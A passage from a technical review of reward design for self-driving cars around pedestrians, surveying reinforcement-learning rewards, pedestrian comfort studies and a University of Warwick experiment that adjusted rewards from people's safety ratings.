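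*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA. The most common measures of success are completion rate, collision rate, deviation from the lane and an overall driving score. None of these covers how people outside the car feel. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that most studies treat pedestrians as part of the environment, along with traffic signals. *Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (2025) has an AI agent write the reward's code and judges the result by how often the trained car completes its task. This automates trial and error but still leaves out how people outside the car feel.

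Some of the old faults are still common. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts points for leaving the middle of the lane, a form of shaping found in the older papers. It also adds points for distance travelled and, at every time step, for speed. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so over a fixed route the speed rewards add up to the same total however fast the car drives. The speed term therefore duplicates the distance term, and it encourages hurrying only if the program discounts later rewards or runs out of time.

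#### A reward for a hidden pedestrian

Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, wrote a reward for almost the situation in the crossing example, except that a parked vehicle may hide the pedestrian. Software examines the camera image and sets a warning flag, c, to 1 if the scene looks dangerous and to 0 otherwise. The reward at each step is then

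- if c = 1: −ζv²/(d + ε), and a further −η if the car hits the pedestrian
- if c = 0: +μv
- always: −ξ(change in speed)²

Here v is the car's speed, d is its distance from the pedestrian, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and the other Greek letters are weights.

The first term, v²/d, is promising because it distinguishes early braking from late braking in the crossing example, which the time-to-collision penalty in the first section does not. When a car brakes evenly to a stop at the pedestrian's path, v²/d always equals twice its deceleration. Over the whole approach, the term adds up to 20 for the car that brakes at once and about 30 for the car that brakes late, which also accumulates penalties while it holds its speed. Experiments are needed to find out whether v²/d tracks fear.

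The flag causes the problem because a pedestrian on the pavement and a crossing in full view both count as low risk, so it would probably stay at 0 in the example. The speed reward then adds up to the same total over 40 m for every car, while braking loses points, so the car that drives past the waiting pedestrian without braking gets the highest return. The collision penalty also depends on the flag, so if the software fails to detect a pedestrian, there is no penalty for hitting that person. In one real street image, the software failed to detect a clearly visible pedestrian who was crossing, possibly because of the road markings under the person's feet.

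When the flag is 1, the reward doesn't penalize standing still, however long it lasts. Asodia and colleagues trained cars on this reward with three algorithms and ran each car 100 times in the heaviest pedestrian traffic, with a van hiding the crossing. The car trained with implicit Q-learning collided 3 times and ran out of time 6 times. The one trained with conservative Q-learning never collided but ran out of time 58 times, and the one trained with behavioral proximal policy optimization collided 9 times and finished the other 91 runs. The same reward produced both overcautious and reckless driving, so a designer who judges a reward by watching one trained car is partly judging the algorithm.

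The evidence that the reward is aligned with human judgment is weak. One annotator looked at 1,315 images from real drives and marked as unsafe those in which the car should yield or take care. The software flagged 28.9% of the images marked unsafe and about 24% of those marked safe. Some of the disagreement came from the annotator's mistakes, such as missing a pedestrian behind a road sign. Asodia and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive and point out that what is safe for a driver may not seem safe to a pedestrian. They give no values for the reward's four weights, so nobody can calculate how many collisions it would allow.

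#### A reward for a simulated pedestrian

In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) wrote a reward function for the pedestrian rather than the car, to create realistic pedestrians for testing cars. The simulated pedestrian gains 40 points for reaching the other side, loses 120 if a vehicle hits it and loses 0.2 per second. It also loses 3 points when a vehicle comes within 3 m, a rough proxy for people's aversion to threatening closeness. They add a further 5 points for progress across the road and label these as shaping, in line with the first check.

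The third check gives a strange result. Ignoring discounting, standing at the kerb for the full 60 seconds scores −12, a crossing that takes 10 seconds scores about +43, and being hit halfway scores about −118. Crossing therefore has a higher expected score than never crossing unless the chance of being hit is above one in three. If the pedestrian can wait for a better gap, a 1% chance of being hit lowers the expected score by the same amount as 8 seconds of waiting. Real people are surely more careful. Yet the trained pedestrian reproduced several known patterns of human behaviour, such as hesitating more in dense traffic, so realistic behaviour is poor evidence that the weights match what people value.

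The 3-point penalty for closeness represents something like fear and equals the penalty for 15 seconds of waiting. Wang and colleagues chose it to make the simulation realistic, and a designer should not copy it into a car's reward. The simulated pedestrian receives the penalty when walking past a car that has stopped for them 2 m away, but not when a car passes 4 m away at 50 km/h.

### Putting everything in money

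Most of these rewards add seconds, metres and collisions using guessed weights. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring every outcome in money instead. The reward would be the expected net gain or loss to everyone affected, with prices based on what people would pay for each outcome. The terms would then share a unit and need no further weights.

Such a price exists for the risk of death. The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $116 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $11.6 million, the figure the US Department of Transportation used for 2020.

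Suppose a passenger's time is worth $18 an hour, or half a cent a second. One point in the draft is then worth half a cent, so the original penalty of 900 points priced a collision at $4.50. The penalty of 10 million points prices it at $50,000, which may be reasonable for a damaged car but is far too low for a pedestrian's death, which would require a penalty of about 2.3 billion points. Converting points to money makes such mistakes easy to see and shows why a single penalty cannot be right for all collisions.

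On this scale, the 2.5-second difference between the two ways of braking is worth 1.25 cents to a single passenger. If avoiding the late approach is worth more than that to the pedestrian, and nobody else is delayed, the car should brake at once. It plausibly is worth more, but this is a guess, because no comparable price for fright is available. Economists can study what pay people accept for dangerous work or what they spend on safer products, but a pedestrian can't buy a gentler approach from a passing car. Researchers could survey people about what they would pay, but those with more money would tend to offer more, and many would object to paying for courtesy from a vehicle they didn't choose to encounter. They might name a much higher sum if asked how much compensation they would want instead. Until someone has a credible price, expressing the reward in money still leaves the missing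 weight unknown.

### The weight that remains

Suppose the designer repairs the draft by removing the stop bonus, moving collisions and yielding into fixed rules, and adding a term −w × D for the unpleasantness of each approach. Let D be 2 for the car that brakes at once and 5 for the late braker, on a 10-point scale. If a trip includes five such crossings, the car that brakes at once has a return of

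100 − 5 × (9 + 2w) = 55 − 10w

If w is above 5.5, staying parked scores higher than even this considerate trip, so the reward fails the second check. If w is 0, the fifth check flags a missing outcome. Every value between these passes, but the car brakes early only if w is above 0.83, so 0.5 and 2 both pass even though they produce noticeably different driving. The values of 2 and 5 for the two approaches are also invented, so somebody has to measure how each approach feels to a pedestrian at the kerb before anyone can settle w.

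## Measuring what makes pedestrians feel safe

To finish the draft reward, the designer needs a formula that expresses D, the unpleasantness of an approach, in quantities the car can measure. Researchers have studied D only indirectly, by asking people how safe an approach felt, recording whether people crossed in front of the car, and changing the car's motion to see what difference that made. Their results suggest which features belong in D and, in a few cases, how much weight one feature should get relative to another.

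### What each instrument records and costs

A questionnaire is the cheapest instrument, takes minutes to complete, and can reach hundreds of people. It records attitudes and habits, such as trust in automated vehicles or how often someone breaks traffic rules, usually as agreement with statements on a five-point scale. But respondents have to imagine the approaching car, and exact speeds and distances are hard to convey in words.

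In a video survey, people watch vehicles approach on screen. *Wait or cross?* used a 15-minute online survey in which 603 people watched nine automated trucks drive past from a pedestrian's viewpoint and pressed a button to choose a gap. This gave one accepted gap per person. For *The Interaction Effects of Autonomous Vehicle Deceleration Style and eHMI Presence*, Tian, Luo and Tan (2025) filmed a real car braking and had 23 people swipe up or down on a tablet as their willingness to cross rose and fell. This produced a curve of each person's willingness over the whole approach.

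Participants in virtual reality studies can physically walk. *Crossing in the dark*, by Lee, Madigan and colleagues, used a room at the University of Leeds with projected walls and a 9 by 4 m floor. Each of the 46 participants faced 66 vehicle approaches, and a computer logged when they stepped out. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half, and participants received £20. Headsets need less space and cost less than a projected room. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (Tran, Parker and Tomitsch, 2024) found 31 studies from 2010 to 2020, all using headsets. In eight, participants only reported a response and did not walk. A later section considers how far virtual behaviour carries over to the street.

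In a field trial with a hidden driver, someone out of sight controls a real vehicle, so people nearby react to the size, sound and motion of what they believe is a driverless machine. Such trials produce fewer encounters. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters* (Jafari, Nguyen and Liu, 2026) reports 158 usable encounters between 32 people and a small remote-controlled robot. With a full-sized car, the experimenters also need a safe site and cannot try the approaches most likely to frighten or injure someone.

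Observing real crossings, usually on video, shows how people behave when they have somewhere to go and could get hurt. It records who crossed, in what gap in traffic and how far from the vehicle, but not how they felt. Because researchers are observing existing traffic, they also can't make one car brake earlier than another or study a kind of vehicle that is not yet on the road.

### Ratings, crossings and choices

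These instruments produce three kinds of data. The first is a rating, which puts a feeling on a scale, such as 1 to 4. The order of the numbers has meaning, but the step from 1 to 2 may be larger than the step from 3 to 4, and two people with the same feeling may choose different numbers. A designer who averages ratings and puts the result into a reward function assumes that the steps are equal.

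The decision to cross or wait has practical consequences for the pedestrian, but it depends on hurry, walking speed and temperament as well as how safe the pedestrian feels. In *Wait or cross?*, for example, people who often broke traffic rules accepted smaller gaps. The decision is also uninformative when everyone makes the same one. When the cars in the Leeds experiment braked, they stopped and waited indefinitely, so everyone eventually crossed, and Lee and colleagues had to compare how long people took to set off.

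Researchers can ask people which of two vehicle approaches they prefer. This requires no rating scale, and if the approaches differ in two features, the answers show how people trade one for the other. But someone who prefers one approach may still find both frightening.

The way an experiment combines these measures can also bias the result. Lee and colleagues asked people to rate safety only after they had crossed between the cars. When the cars kept their speed, people crossed in only 14% of the trials with a 3-second gap, and they rated those crossings 1.84 out of 4 on average. That average excludes everyone who stayed at the kerb because the gap felt too dangerous, so it probably overstates how safe the gap felt.

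### Turning accepted gaps into a number

A choice model converts yes-or-no decisions into weights. The usual one for crossings is the logit model, which gives the probability that a person crosses as

P(cross) = 1 / (1 + e^(−V))

Here V is the advantage of crossing over waiting. If V is 0, the person is equally likely to do either, and as V rises the probability approaches 1. V is a weighted sum of features, like the reward function itself. For cars that did not brake, Lee and colleagues estimated

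V = −6.46 + 6.17 × (gap is 5 s) + 0.80 × (speed is 30 mph) − 0.51 × (it is night)

Each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The baseline is a 3-second gap in front of a car at 25 mph (40 km/h) in daylight. The model also included a term for age, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This example leaves age at its baseline.

For a 5-second gap with the other features at baseline, V is −6.46 + 6.17 = −0.29, so the probability of crossing is 1/(1 + e^0.29), or about 43%. For a 3-second gap it is only 0.2%. The actual shares, averaged over all conditions, were higher, at 56% and 14%. Most of the difference is probably because boldness varies between participants in the model, and the formula describes someone in the middle. A few people who cross in almost any gap raise the overall share without changing the middle person's behaviour.

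Dividing the weights by the effect of one extra second of gap converts them from the arbitrary units of V into seconds, which are more useful. If V rises in a straight line between the two gaps, each extra second adds 3.09. The middle person is then evenly split at a gap of about 5.1 s. Darkness raises that gap by 0.17 s (0.51/3.09), and the higher speed lowers it by 0.26 s. Only two gaps were tested, so the straight line is an assumption.

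A designer still can't copy these weights into the car's reward. V describes how a pedestrian weighs crossing now against waiting, but the missing weight w is for weighing the pedestrian's discomfort against the passenger's delay. Crossing decisions don't reveal w, because the pedestrian doesn't bear the passenger's delay.

### Time gap and speed

People in the truck survey accepted an average gap of 5.35 s. Only about 10% accepted 3 s or less, and fewer than 1% accepted 2 s. The trucks drove at a constant 20 km/h, and the gaps between them grew from 2 to 9 s. Someone who would have accepted 4.2 s therefore had to wait for the 5-second gap, which raises the average, while impatience after several trucks may have lowered it. Three quarters of the respondents were men and 79% were under 35, so the average is only a rough estimate for pedestrians in general.

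The virtual-reality results are similar. Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023), in *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians’ crossing decisions*, had 30 people face a single car on a one-lane road. When the car kept its speed, hardly anyone crossed with 3 s to collision, and over half crossed with 6 s. The studies differ much more in distance than in time. At 20 km/h, 5.35 s is about 30 m, while at 25 mph the even split of 5.1 s is about 57 m. The vehicles and methods were different, but this suggests that time is a better basis for the feature than distance.

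The evidence on speed is less consistent. In the Leeds experiment by Lee and colleagues, people crossed in front of non-braking cars more often at 30 mph (37%) than at 25 mph (33%). But in most of the street observations reviewed in *Wait or cross?*, people were less likely to accept a gap in front of a faster vehicle. Part of the conflict may come from how the studies define a gap. A car 5 s away is 67 m away at 30 mph but only 56 m away at 25 mph, and people seem to judge partly by distance. If the distance is fixed instead, the faster car leaves less time to cross.

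Among people who crossed, Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in safety ratings between the two speeds. A designer who took crossing as a sign of comfort would nevertheless conclude from the same experiment that pedestrians feel more comfortable around faster cars.

Slow cars can mislead people too. Tian and colleagues showed participants short clips of an approaching car and asked whether it was stopping or passing. When the car was 6 s away and driving at a steady 25 km/h, nearly 90% at first thought it was stopping for them. When it was 3 s away, about 65% thought so. A car that slows down to seem less threatening, but is not going to stop, may therefore lead a pedestrian to step out.

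### When and how hard the car brakes

The early and late braking in the Leeds experiment by Tian and colleagues closely resembled the two policies in the crossing example. In one pair of trials, the car approached at 40 km/h from 33 m away. It either braked at once at 2.00 m/s² or kept its speed for 1.5 s and then braked at 4.36 m/s². In both trials it stopped 2.5 m short of the pedestrian.

Some people crossed right away in the initial gap, and did so about equally often whether the car was going to brake early, late or not at all. Those who did not cross then were more likely to set off before the car had stopped if it braked early, and tended to wait for a complete stop if it braked late. In the clips, people also recognised a yielding car more reliably if it had braked early.

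In the crossing example, the car starts 4 seconds away under both policies. At that gap, the logit model gives a 3% chance that the middle person crosses at once, so nearly everyone would wait and watch how the car slows.

Tian and colleagues suggest that pedestrians might be watching how quickly the time to collision falls. While a car keeps its speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. If the car is braking evenly to a stop at the pedestrian's path, it falls by only half a second every second. People can detect the difference from how quickly the car's image grows, and participants judged more often that a car was stopping when its time to collision fell more slowly. The early braker in the example shows this slower fall for 8 s before it stops, and the late braker for 3 s.

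Tian, Luo and Tan measured feelings more directly. Their filmed car was travelling at 50 km/h when it was 50 m from the camera, and it always stopped at the same place. Anxiety and perceived risk rose as the braking became more aggressive. Viewers were less willing to cross during the last two seconds of aggressive braking than of mild braking, and the difference persisted a second after the car had stopped. Seven seconds before the stop, they had been more willing to cross in front of the car that braked aggressively, presumably because it was still farther away. Anyone using such ratings therefore has to choose which moment of the car's approach to use.

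In a third style, the car first braked gently, then kept a fairly high speed and braked hard at the end. During the last three seconds, viewers were significantly less willing to cross in front of this car than in front of the mild one. In interviews, they explained that the early braking suggested the car would stop, but the later speed made them doubt it. So braking early may not reassure people if the car doesn't keep braking the same way.

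Tran and colleagues report that earlier headset studies found the same general preference. Slowing down early signaled that the vehicle would yield and made people comfortable, while late, abrupt braking seemed aggressive and reduced trust.

The evidence that people prefer early, gentle braking is fairly consistent, but it doesn't separate the effect of braking early from that of braking gently. A car that has to stop at a given line from a given speed must brake harder if it starts later, so the experiments changed both at once. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the cars always began to brake 30 m from the crossing path, at 2.3 m/s² from 25 mph and 3.3 m/s² from 30 mph. People who had waited for the car to slow down gave similar safety ratings at both speeds. This is a slight hint that where a car starts braking may matter more than how hard it brakes, but most of these ratings were already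 near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference.

### Passing distance and the robot in the hallway

A car that does not stop may pass close to someone waiting at the kerb. The robot study measured both comfort and several features of the motion in the same passing encounters. The robot and a volunteer moved towards each other along a hallway 3.2 m wide, and the robot steered around the volunteer at 1.4 or 2.8 m/s. Each volunteer did five trials at one speed and rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

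Jafari and colleagues compared the features by distance correlation, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for an exact one and does not assume the relationship is linear. The lowest time to collision scored 0.269, the minimum distance 0.219 and the robot's speed 0.214. Sideways distance when passing scored 0.167, which was not statistically significant. The significant associations are all weak by everyday standards, though Jafari and colleagues call them moderate, and the study does not show that the gap between 0.269 and 0.219 is more than chance. The result for speed is also based on two groups of 16 people, whose average comfort ratings were 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher one.

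The team then built three predictors of whether a person was comfortable, meaning a rating of 4 or 5. The best used all six features they had measured and was right in 66% of the 145 encounters with complete data. However, people were comfortable in 95 of those encounters, so always guessing "comfortable" would also have been right 66% of the time. The predictions were still related to comfort, since the odds that a person was comfortable were 3.67 times as high when the predictor said they would be as when it did not. But Jafari and colleagues tested it on the same data they had used to set its thresholds, so it would probably do worse with new people.

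Comfort rose steeply as the minimum distance increased to about 0.5 m and then levelled off. For sideways distance, the highest ratings came at 0.75 to 1 m. Earlier robot experiments that the team cites found that comfort kept rising with sideways distance, and that people wanted more room from a faster robot. A reward term could reflect this interaction by requiring a clearance that grows with speed:

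max(0, d₀ + kv − d)

Here d is the passing distance, v is the car's speed, d₀ is the clearance people want from a vehicle that is barely moving, and k is the extra clearance they want for each additional metre per second. The penalty is zero when the car leaves enough room. This would correct the simulated pedestrian's reward in the previous section, which did not depend on speed.

The main lesson that carries over from robots to cars is that distance alone is a poor measure of comfort and should be considered alongside the time left before contact. The numbers almost certainly do not carry over, because a car passing half a metre away at 50 km/h would frighten most people, and even the faster robot moved at only 10 km/h. The robot was also far lighter than a car, and it met people who were walking towards it in a space they shared.

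The best single feature, lowest time to collision, also fails in the crossing example. The robot never stopped for anyone, so its lowest time to collision described how close the encounter came to contact. For a car that stops at the line, the lowest value is zero under both policies, so the feature cannot distinguish them.

### Lights, bystanders, age and darkness

#### Light signals

In *You'll Never Walk Alone* (Alam, Dey and colleagues, 2025), 50 people in headsets pressed a trigger whenever crossing felt unsafe, and how hard they pressed was recorded on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 37.7 when the car kept its speed and 27.0 when it yielded. A light bar that changed its pattern as the car began to yield had a smaller effect. It lowered the overall average from 34.2 to 30.6, mostly in trials where the car yielded. The light bar had a larger effect on ratings of how well people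 understood the car's intention, which rose from 57 to 79. These are plain averages without significance tests.

In the video study, a sign reading "please cross" in Chinese reduced anxiety and perceived risk under every style of braking and narrowed the differences between the styles. Lee and colleagues found that, with a pulsing light band, people who had waited for the car to slow down set off about 0.6 s sooner but did not rate the crossing as significantly safer. Written instructions may reassure people more than a coloured light does, or the ratings at Leeds may already have been too high to rise much.

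Tian, Luo and Tan suggest that a sign could let a car brake in the way that suits its occupants without upsetting pedestrians. This would create a loophole in a reward function, since the car could brake late and use the sign to offset the pedestrians' fright. In the light-band experiment described in the first section, a signal that contradicted the car's motion led about a third of the participants to step onto the road. Lee and colleagues got a milder result in a similar test, with one simulated collision in 58 trials with younger people and none with older people. Their participants had less reason to rely on the light, because they had seen it in only a quarter of the earlier trials and the gap was only 3 s. A designer can avoid the loophole by scoring the car's motion as if the signal were off.

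#### Other pedestrians

Alam and colleagues also placed a second, motionless pedestrian 2 to 10 m from the participant. When participants could see this person, they rated that person's influence on their decision at 34 out of 100, compared with 9 when the person stood behind them. Yet the trigger readings were almost the same, at 31.9 and 32.9, and barely changed with the distance between the two pedestrians. People may overestimate such influences when asked afterwards.

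A motionless figure is a weak test of social influence, however. The studies reviewed in *Wait or cross?* found that larger groups accept smaller gaps in traffic on real streets. Only one of the 31 headset studies in the earlier review had virtual pedestrians who crossed alongside the participant, and it found no significant effect.

#### Age

Lee and colleagues compared 29 people aged 18 to 35 with 17 people aged 64 to 77. The two groups were about equally likely to cross in front of a car that kept its speed. When the car braked and people waited for it to slow down, the older group took about a second longer to start crossing (7.2 s versus 6.1 s).

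It is unclear whether older or younger people felt safer. Lee and colleagues report in their results that older people felt significantly safer in front of cars that did not brake, with average ratings of 3.72 and 2.46, but write in their discussion that older people felt less safe. The volunteers were also fit enough to walk back and forth for an hour and a half, which many people in their seventies are not.

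*Wait or cross?* reviews street studies in which older pedestrians accepted larger gaps than younger ones. But in a video experiment it covers, older people made the same decisions as younger ones, without allowing for their slower walking. A gap that feels comfortable to them could therefore be too short. Children are also a concern, because one of the headset studies found that they rushed across when a fast car left only a narrow gap.

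#### Darkness

At Leeds, people crossed slightly less often at night than by day in front of cars that kept their speed (34% compared with 37%). Those who waited for a braking car also rated the crossing a little less safe at night (3.29 compared with 3.51). The light band removed most of the extra hesitation that darkness caused. Among other experiments cited by Lee and colleagues, one found shorter waits at night and another found no effect on which gaps people took. The projected night scene had working street lamps and headlights, which may have made crossing easier than on a darker road.

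### Candidate features for the crossing

The table lists features based on these findings and their values for the two cars in the crossing example. The required deceleration is the steady braking needed to stop at the line, and it equals half the v²/d term from the emergency-braking reward in the previous section.

| Finding | Candidate feature | Early braker | Late braker | Do the studies conflict? |
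|---|---|---|---|---|
| People refuse short time gaps | Time to collision when the pedestrian could first step out | 4 s | 4 s | No |
| Speed affects crossing and comfort | Speed when 15 m from the line | 6.1 m/s | 10 m/s | Yes, on whether people cross less in front of faster cars |
| People prefer early, gentle braking | Highest required deceleration | 1.25 m/s² | 3.3 m/s² | No, but start and force changed together |
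| Interrupted braking creates doubt | Seconds without braking after braking has begun | 0 s | 0 s | One study only |
| Close passes feel worse, perhaps more so at speed | Shortfall from a clearance that grows with speed | none, the car stops | none, the car stops | Yes, on sideways distance |
| Signals help people understand the car | No reward, but a penalty if signal and motion disagree | no signal | no signal | Yes, on whether people feel safer |
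| Bystanders affect decisions | None yet | – | – | Yes |
| Older people wait longer for a braking car | A larger margin where many older people cross | same for both | same for both | Yes, on how safe they feel |
| People are more cautious in the dark | A larger margin at night | same for both | same for both | Yes |

The two cars differ only in the speed and braking rows, and the late braker does worse in both. That supports the assumption that D is higher for late braking. But the two rows largely measure the same thing, because a car that brakes late is still fast when it gets close. Including both would count it twice, so the required deceleration alone is a reasonable first choice. No experiment described here has tested whether required deceleration predicts fear.

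The designer also has to decide how to combine the values of D over the approach. The late approach is 2.7 times as unpleasant as the early one if the designer uses the highest value, but only 1.5 times if the designer uses the total over time. A pedestrian might remember one alarming moment or the whole approach, and the published ratings do not show which.

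## Adjusting the reward from pedestrians' ratings

The studies in the previous section only measured how people felt about a vehicle. In 2024, researchers at the University of Warwick published an experiment that also used people's answers to change how the vehicle drove. Students guided a pedestrian across a simulated road and rated how safe the car's driving seemed. Their ratings determined which reward function was used for the next car they met. The ratings rose a little at first and then levelled off.

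### A small simulator and three reward terms

The researchers built the simulator with Pygame, a set of Python modules for writing video games. The car and the pedestrian move on a flat grid of 640 by 480 pixels. At each time step the car stays put or moves 1, 2 or 3 pixels in one of eight directions. The pedestrian moves at most 2 pixels per step, so the car can always get out of the way. The reward at each step is

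r = v/v_max + (1 − δ/δ_max) + (1 − Δ/360°) − 3

Here v is the car's speed, δ is its distance from its destination and Δ is the change in its heading. Each of the first three terms lies between 0 and 1, so the total is never above zero. The penalty is smallest when the car drives fast and straight towards its destination. A collision ends the drive with an unlimited penalty, and reaching the destination adds a bonus that brings the total for the most direct route up to zero.

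In early training runs, the car drove off the edge of the screen because that ended the drive and stopped the losses. This is a loophole of the kind described earlier. The researchers closed it by blocking any action that would take the car off the screen, without changing the reward.

The researchers trained a base policy on this reward over 1.5 million practice drives, using a neural network that estimates the return from each possible action. Each of the reward's three terms could have five settings, which gives 125 combinations. Retraining the car between trials would have taken too long, so they trained a policy for each combination in advance, starting from the base policy and continuing for a fixed number of further drives.

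### From a rating to the next car

The participants were 124 Warwick students, who received course credit. Each completed 50 trials of 10 to 25 seconds, in five blocks of ten, using a keyboard to steer the pedestrian. After every trial, they rated the car's speed, position and steering from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe), and judged whether a human or a computer had been driving. Each block restarted from the base policy. In the seventh trial of each block, the students encountered a comparison car, driven either by a policy trained on a constant reward per step or by a researcher.

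Each rating sets a parameter, θ, for the matching reward term. A rating of −3 or −2 sets θ to −2, a rating of 2 or 3 sets it to 2, and ratings of −1, 0 and 1 stay unchanged. Suppose a student rates the base policy's speed 0, its position −1 and its steering −3. The parameters become 0, −1 and −2, and the program loads the policy trained with that combination for the next trial.

If the student finds the new car's steering acceptable and rates it 0, the steering parameter goes back to 0, the setting that the student has just rated −3. As the researchers describe it, the rule uses only the latest rating. A policy stays in use only while its ratings match its own parameters, so a car with −2 on every term could be rated −3 on every trial and still keep being shown. A rule that also used earlier ratings could keep changing the parameter in whichever direction had improved the ratings.

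### What the exponent does to a term

The parameter changes an exponent on its term. For example, when the car has 19% of the maximum distance left to go, the distance term is 0.81. An exponent of 2 lowers it to 0.66, and an exponent of 0.5 raises it to 0.9. Training responds to differences between outcomes, so the amount the term increases when the car covers the remaining distance matters more than the term's current value. That increase is 0.19 under the base reward, 0.34 with an exponent of 2 and 0.10 with an exponent of 0.5.

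The researchers say that good ratings bend the curve as exponents above 1 do, and poor ratings bend it as exponents between 0 and 1 do. They wanted a good rating to reinforce the car's current behaviour and a poor one to weaken it, so that the car would try something else. The ratings seem to have the opposite effect on steering. The table shows the value of the steering term after different turns.

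| Exponent | Straight on | 45° turn | 90° turn | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.14 | 1.33 | Sharp turns earn more |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Turning makes no difference |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | Sharp turns cost a little |
| 1 (base reward) | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | Sharp turns cost more |
| 2 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.56 | Sharp turns cost most |

With an exponent of 0.5, the penalty for a right-angle turn is 0.13 points instead of 0.25. A student who complained about swerving would therefore have got a car with about half the penalty for swerving. The speed term has a related problem, because it rises with speed for any positive exponent. A low rating can reduce the reward for the last bit of speed, but it can never make slowing down earn points in itself.

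The first two rows matter because the published equation uses θ itself as the exponent. A neutral rating then gives an exponent of 0, which makes the term constant. Restoring the base reward would take an exponent of 1, although the researchers state that a parameter of 0 restores it. A negative rating would give a negative exponent and reward the car for turning sharply or staying away from its destination. It would also produce positive rewards, which the researchers say their design rules out.

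The printed equation most likely contains a misprint. An exponent of 2^θ, for example, would give ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, which fits everything the team says about the curves. The team has made its anonymised data public, but the code that trained the 125 policies would be the best evidence of which formula it used. If the code did follow the printed equation, the experiment provides very little evidence about whether feedback works.

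### What the students reported

The base policy's speed had a median rating of 0 throughout. The median ratings for its position and steering started at −1 and improved immediately after the first trial. Averaged over the three questions, the median rating rose from −1.33 on the first trial to −0.66 on the tenth (p = 0.005). An average of three whole numbers moves in steps of a third, so this is a rise of two steps. The typical change may have been smaller, because if the significance test treated the two sets of ratings as independent, the reported figures imply that the mean rose by only about 0.3 points.

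In the first two blocks, ratings were significantly higher on the last trial than on the first, but not in the other three. Even after the improvement, the median rating remained on the unsafe side of neutral.

The students gave cars driven by researchers a median rating of +1.67 and cars driven by computer a median of −0.67. They gave the worst steering ratings to erratic cars, which often made large changes of heading. The paper reports an identical test result for two different comparisons, so the exact significance of the gap between human and computer driving is unclear, but a difference of more than two points on this scale is unlikely to be due to chance.

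The comparison with the constant-reward car is less favorable to the method, because the adjusted cars did not clearly beat it. The constant-reward car had no reward terms for speed, distance or steering and received no feedback, yet its median rating was −0.33 and changed little from block to block. The researchers report a statistically significant difference between the two kinds of car but also conclude that participants saw no discernible difference between them.

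### Other explanations for the rise and the plateau

The researchers offer several explanations for why the ratings stopped improving. There may have been no better policy among the 125, the students may have changed their expectations as they got used to the system, or the ratings may have been settling after a temporary swing. The car may also have been close to the best behaviour available and received lower ratings when it departed from that behaviour. Students rated human-driven cars much higher in the same simulator, so any such optimum was a limit of the policies.

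Familiarity could also explain the initial rise, since people may feel safer just from seeing the car several times. Returning to the base policy at the start of each block partly controls for this. If the students had only become more generous, their ratings should have stayed high when the original car came back, but the second block again ended higher than it began. The steady ratings of the constant-reward car also count against a general drift. Still, the base policy always came first within a block, so it is hard to separate the effect of the policy from that of the order.

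Some of the jump in ratings after the first trial could also come from extra training rather than the students' feedback. The alternatives had more practice drives than the base policy, and the car at the start of each block may not have had the same extra practice. A second group of students could test this by meeting the same sequences of cars as the first group, but their ratings would not affect which cars came next. If their ratings rose just as much, the feedback would not be the cause.

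None of the computer-driven cars was fully trained, and the researchers attribute much of the gap between them and the human drivers to this. Many cars got near their destination and then wandered away from it. Cars travelling from right to left typically covered about three quarters of the route before their movements started to look random. Students saw this worse direction less often because about 75% of the drives went from left to right, for reasons the researchers could not explain. Because the cars were not fully trained, the students were often judging whether a car could drive at all, whereas both cars in the crossing example drive competently and differ only in when they brake.

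### No term for the pedestrian

The reward had no term for how close the car came to the pedestrian, the kind of omission that Knox and colleagues' missing-outcome check is designed to catch. The car's observations included the pedestrian's position, but the pedestrian affected the reward only if the car hit them. Ratings could rescale the three existing terms but could not add one for distance.

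The question about position probably made this worse. A pedestrian who says that a car's position is unsafe may well mean that it came too close, but in this experiment the answer changed how strongly the car was drawn to its destination. The answers about speed had a similar problem, because pedestrians mostly gave extreme ratings to cars that strayed from the route or kept closely to it. People seem to have based all three answers on an overall impression of the car, while the program used each answer as a separate instruction.

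In separate work, Richard Fox, one of the Warwick researchers, used a reward that fell as the car got nearer to the pedestrian. On his university page, he describes a survey in which 136 people judged a car trained with slight variations of this reward in a different simulator. He lists the analysis as still under way. Crosato and colleagues also included a separate reward term for the pedestrian. If a pedestrian's rating had adjusted the weight of such a term, it might have changed the behaviour the pedestrian was complaining about.

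*Perceived Safety of Workers in Encounters with Large Industrial AGVs* (2026), a study of automated vehicles in industrial workplaces, suggests two more features. Participants named their sideways distance from the vehicle and the point at which it began to avoid them as the main sources of discomfort. The study had only ten participants and did not settle how speed affects these preferences, but both features are easy to measure. For a car at a crossing, the point where it starts to brake is a close equivalent of the second feature.

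Fox and others fear that pedestrians will exploit cars that yield. The researchers in the Warwick experiment found no sign of this in how the students moved, although many students stopped or lingered, apparently to watch the car. This is weak reassurance, because the cars wandered at random and so did nothing predictable that pedestrians could exploit. The students' ratings also did not correspond to how confidently they moved.

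### Loops that keep a record

In *Improving External Communication of Automated Vehicles Using Bayesian Optimization* (2025), Colley, Jansen and colleagues ran a similar loop with a better way of choosing what to try next. In virtual reality, 37 people each crossed a road 20 times in front of an automated car that stopped for them. The car's driving stayed the same, but the signal on its front changed. The signal had nine adjustable settings, including its colour, size and blinking rate and the loudness of a voice announcing "Stopping".

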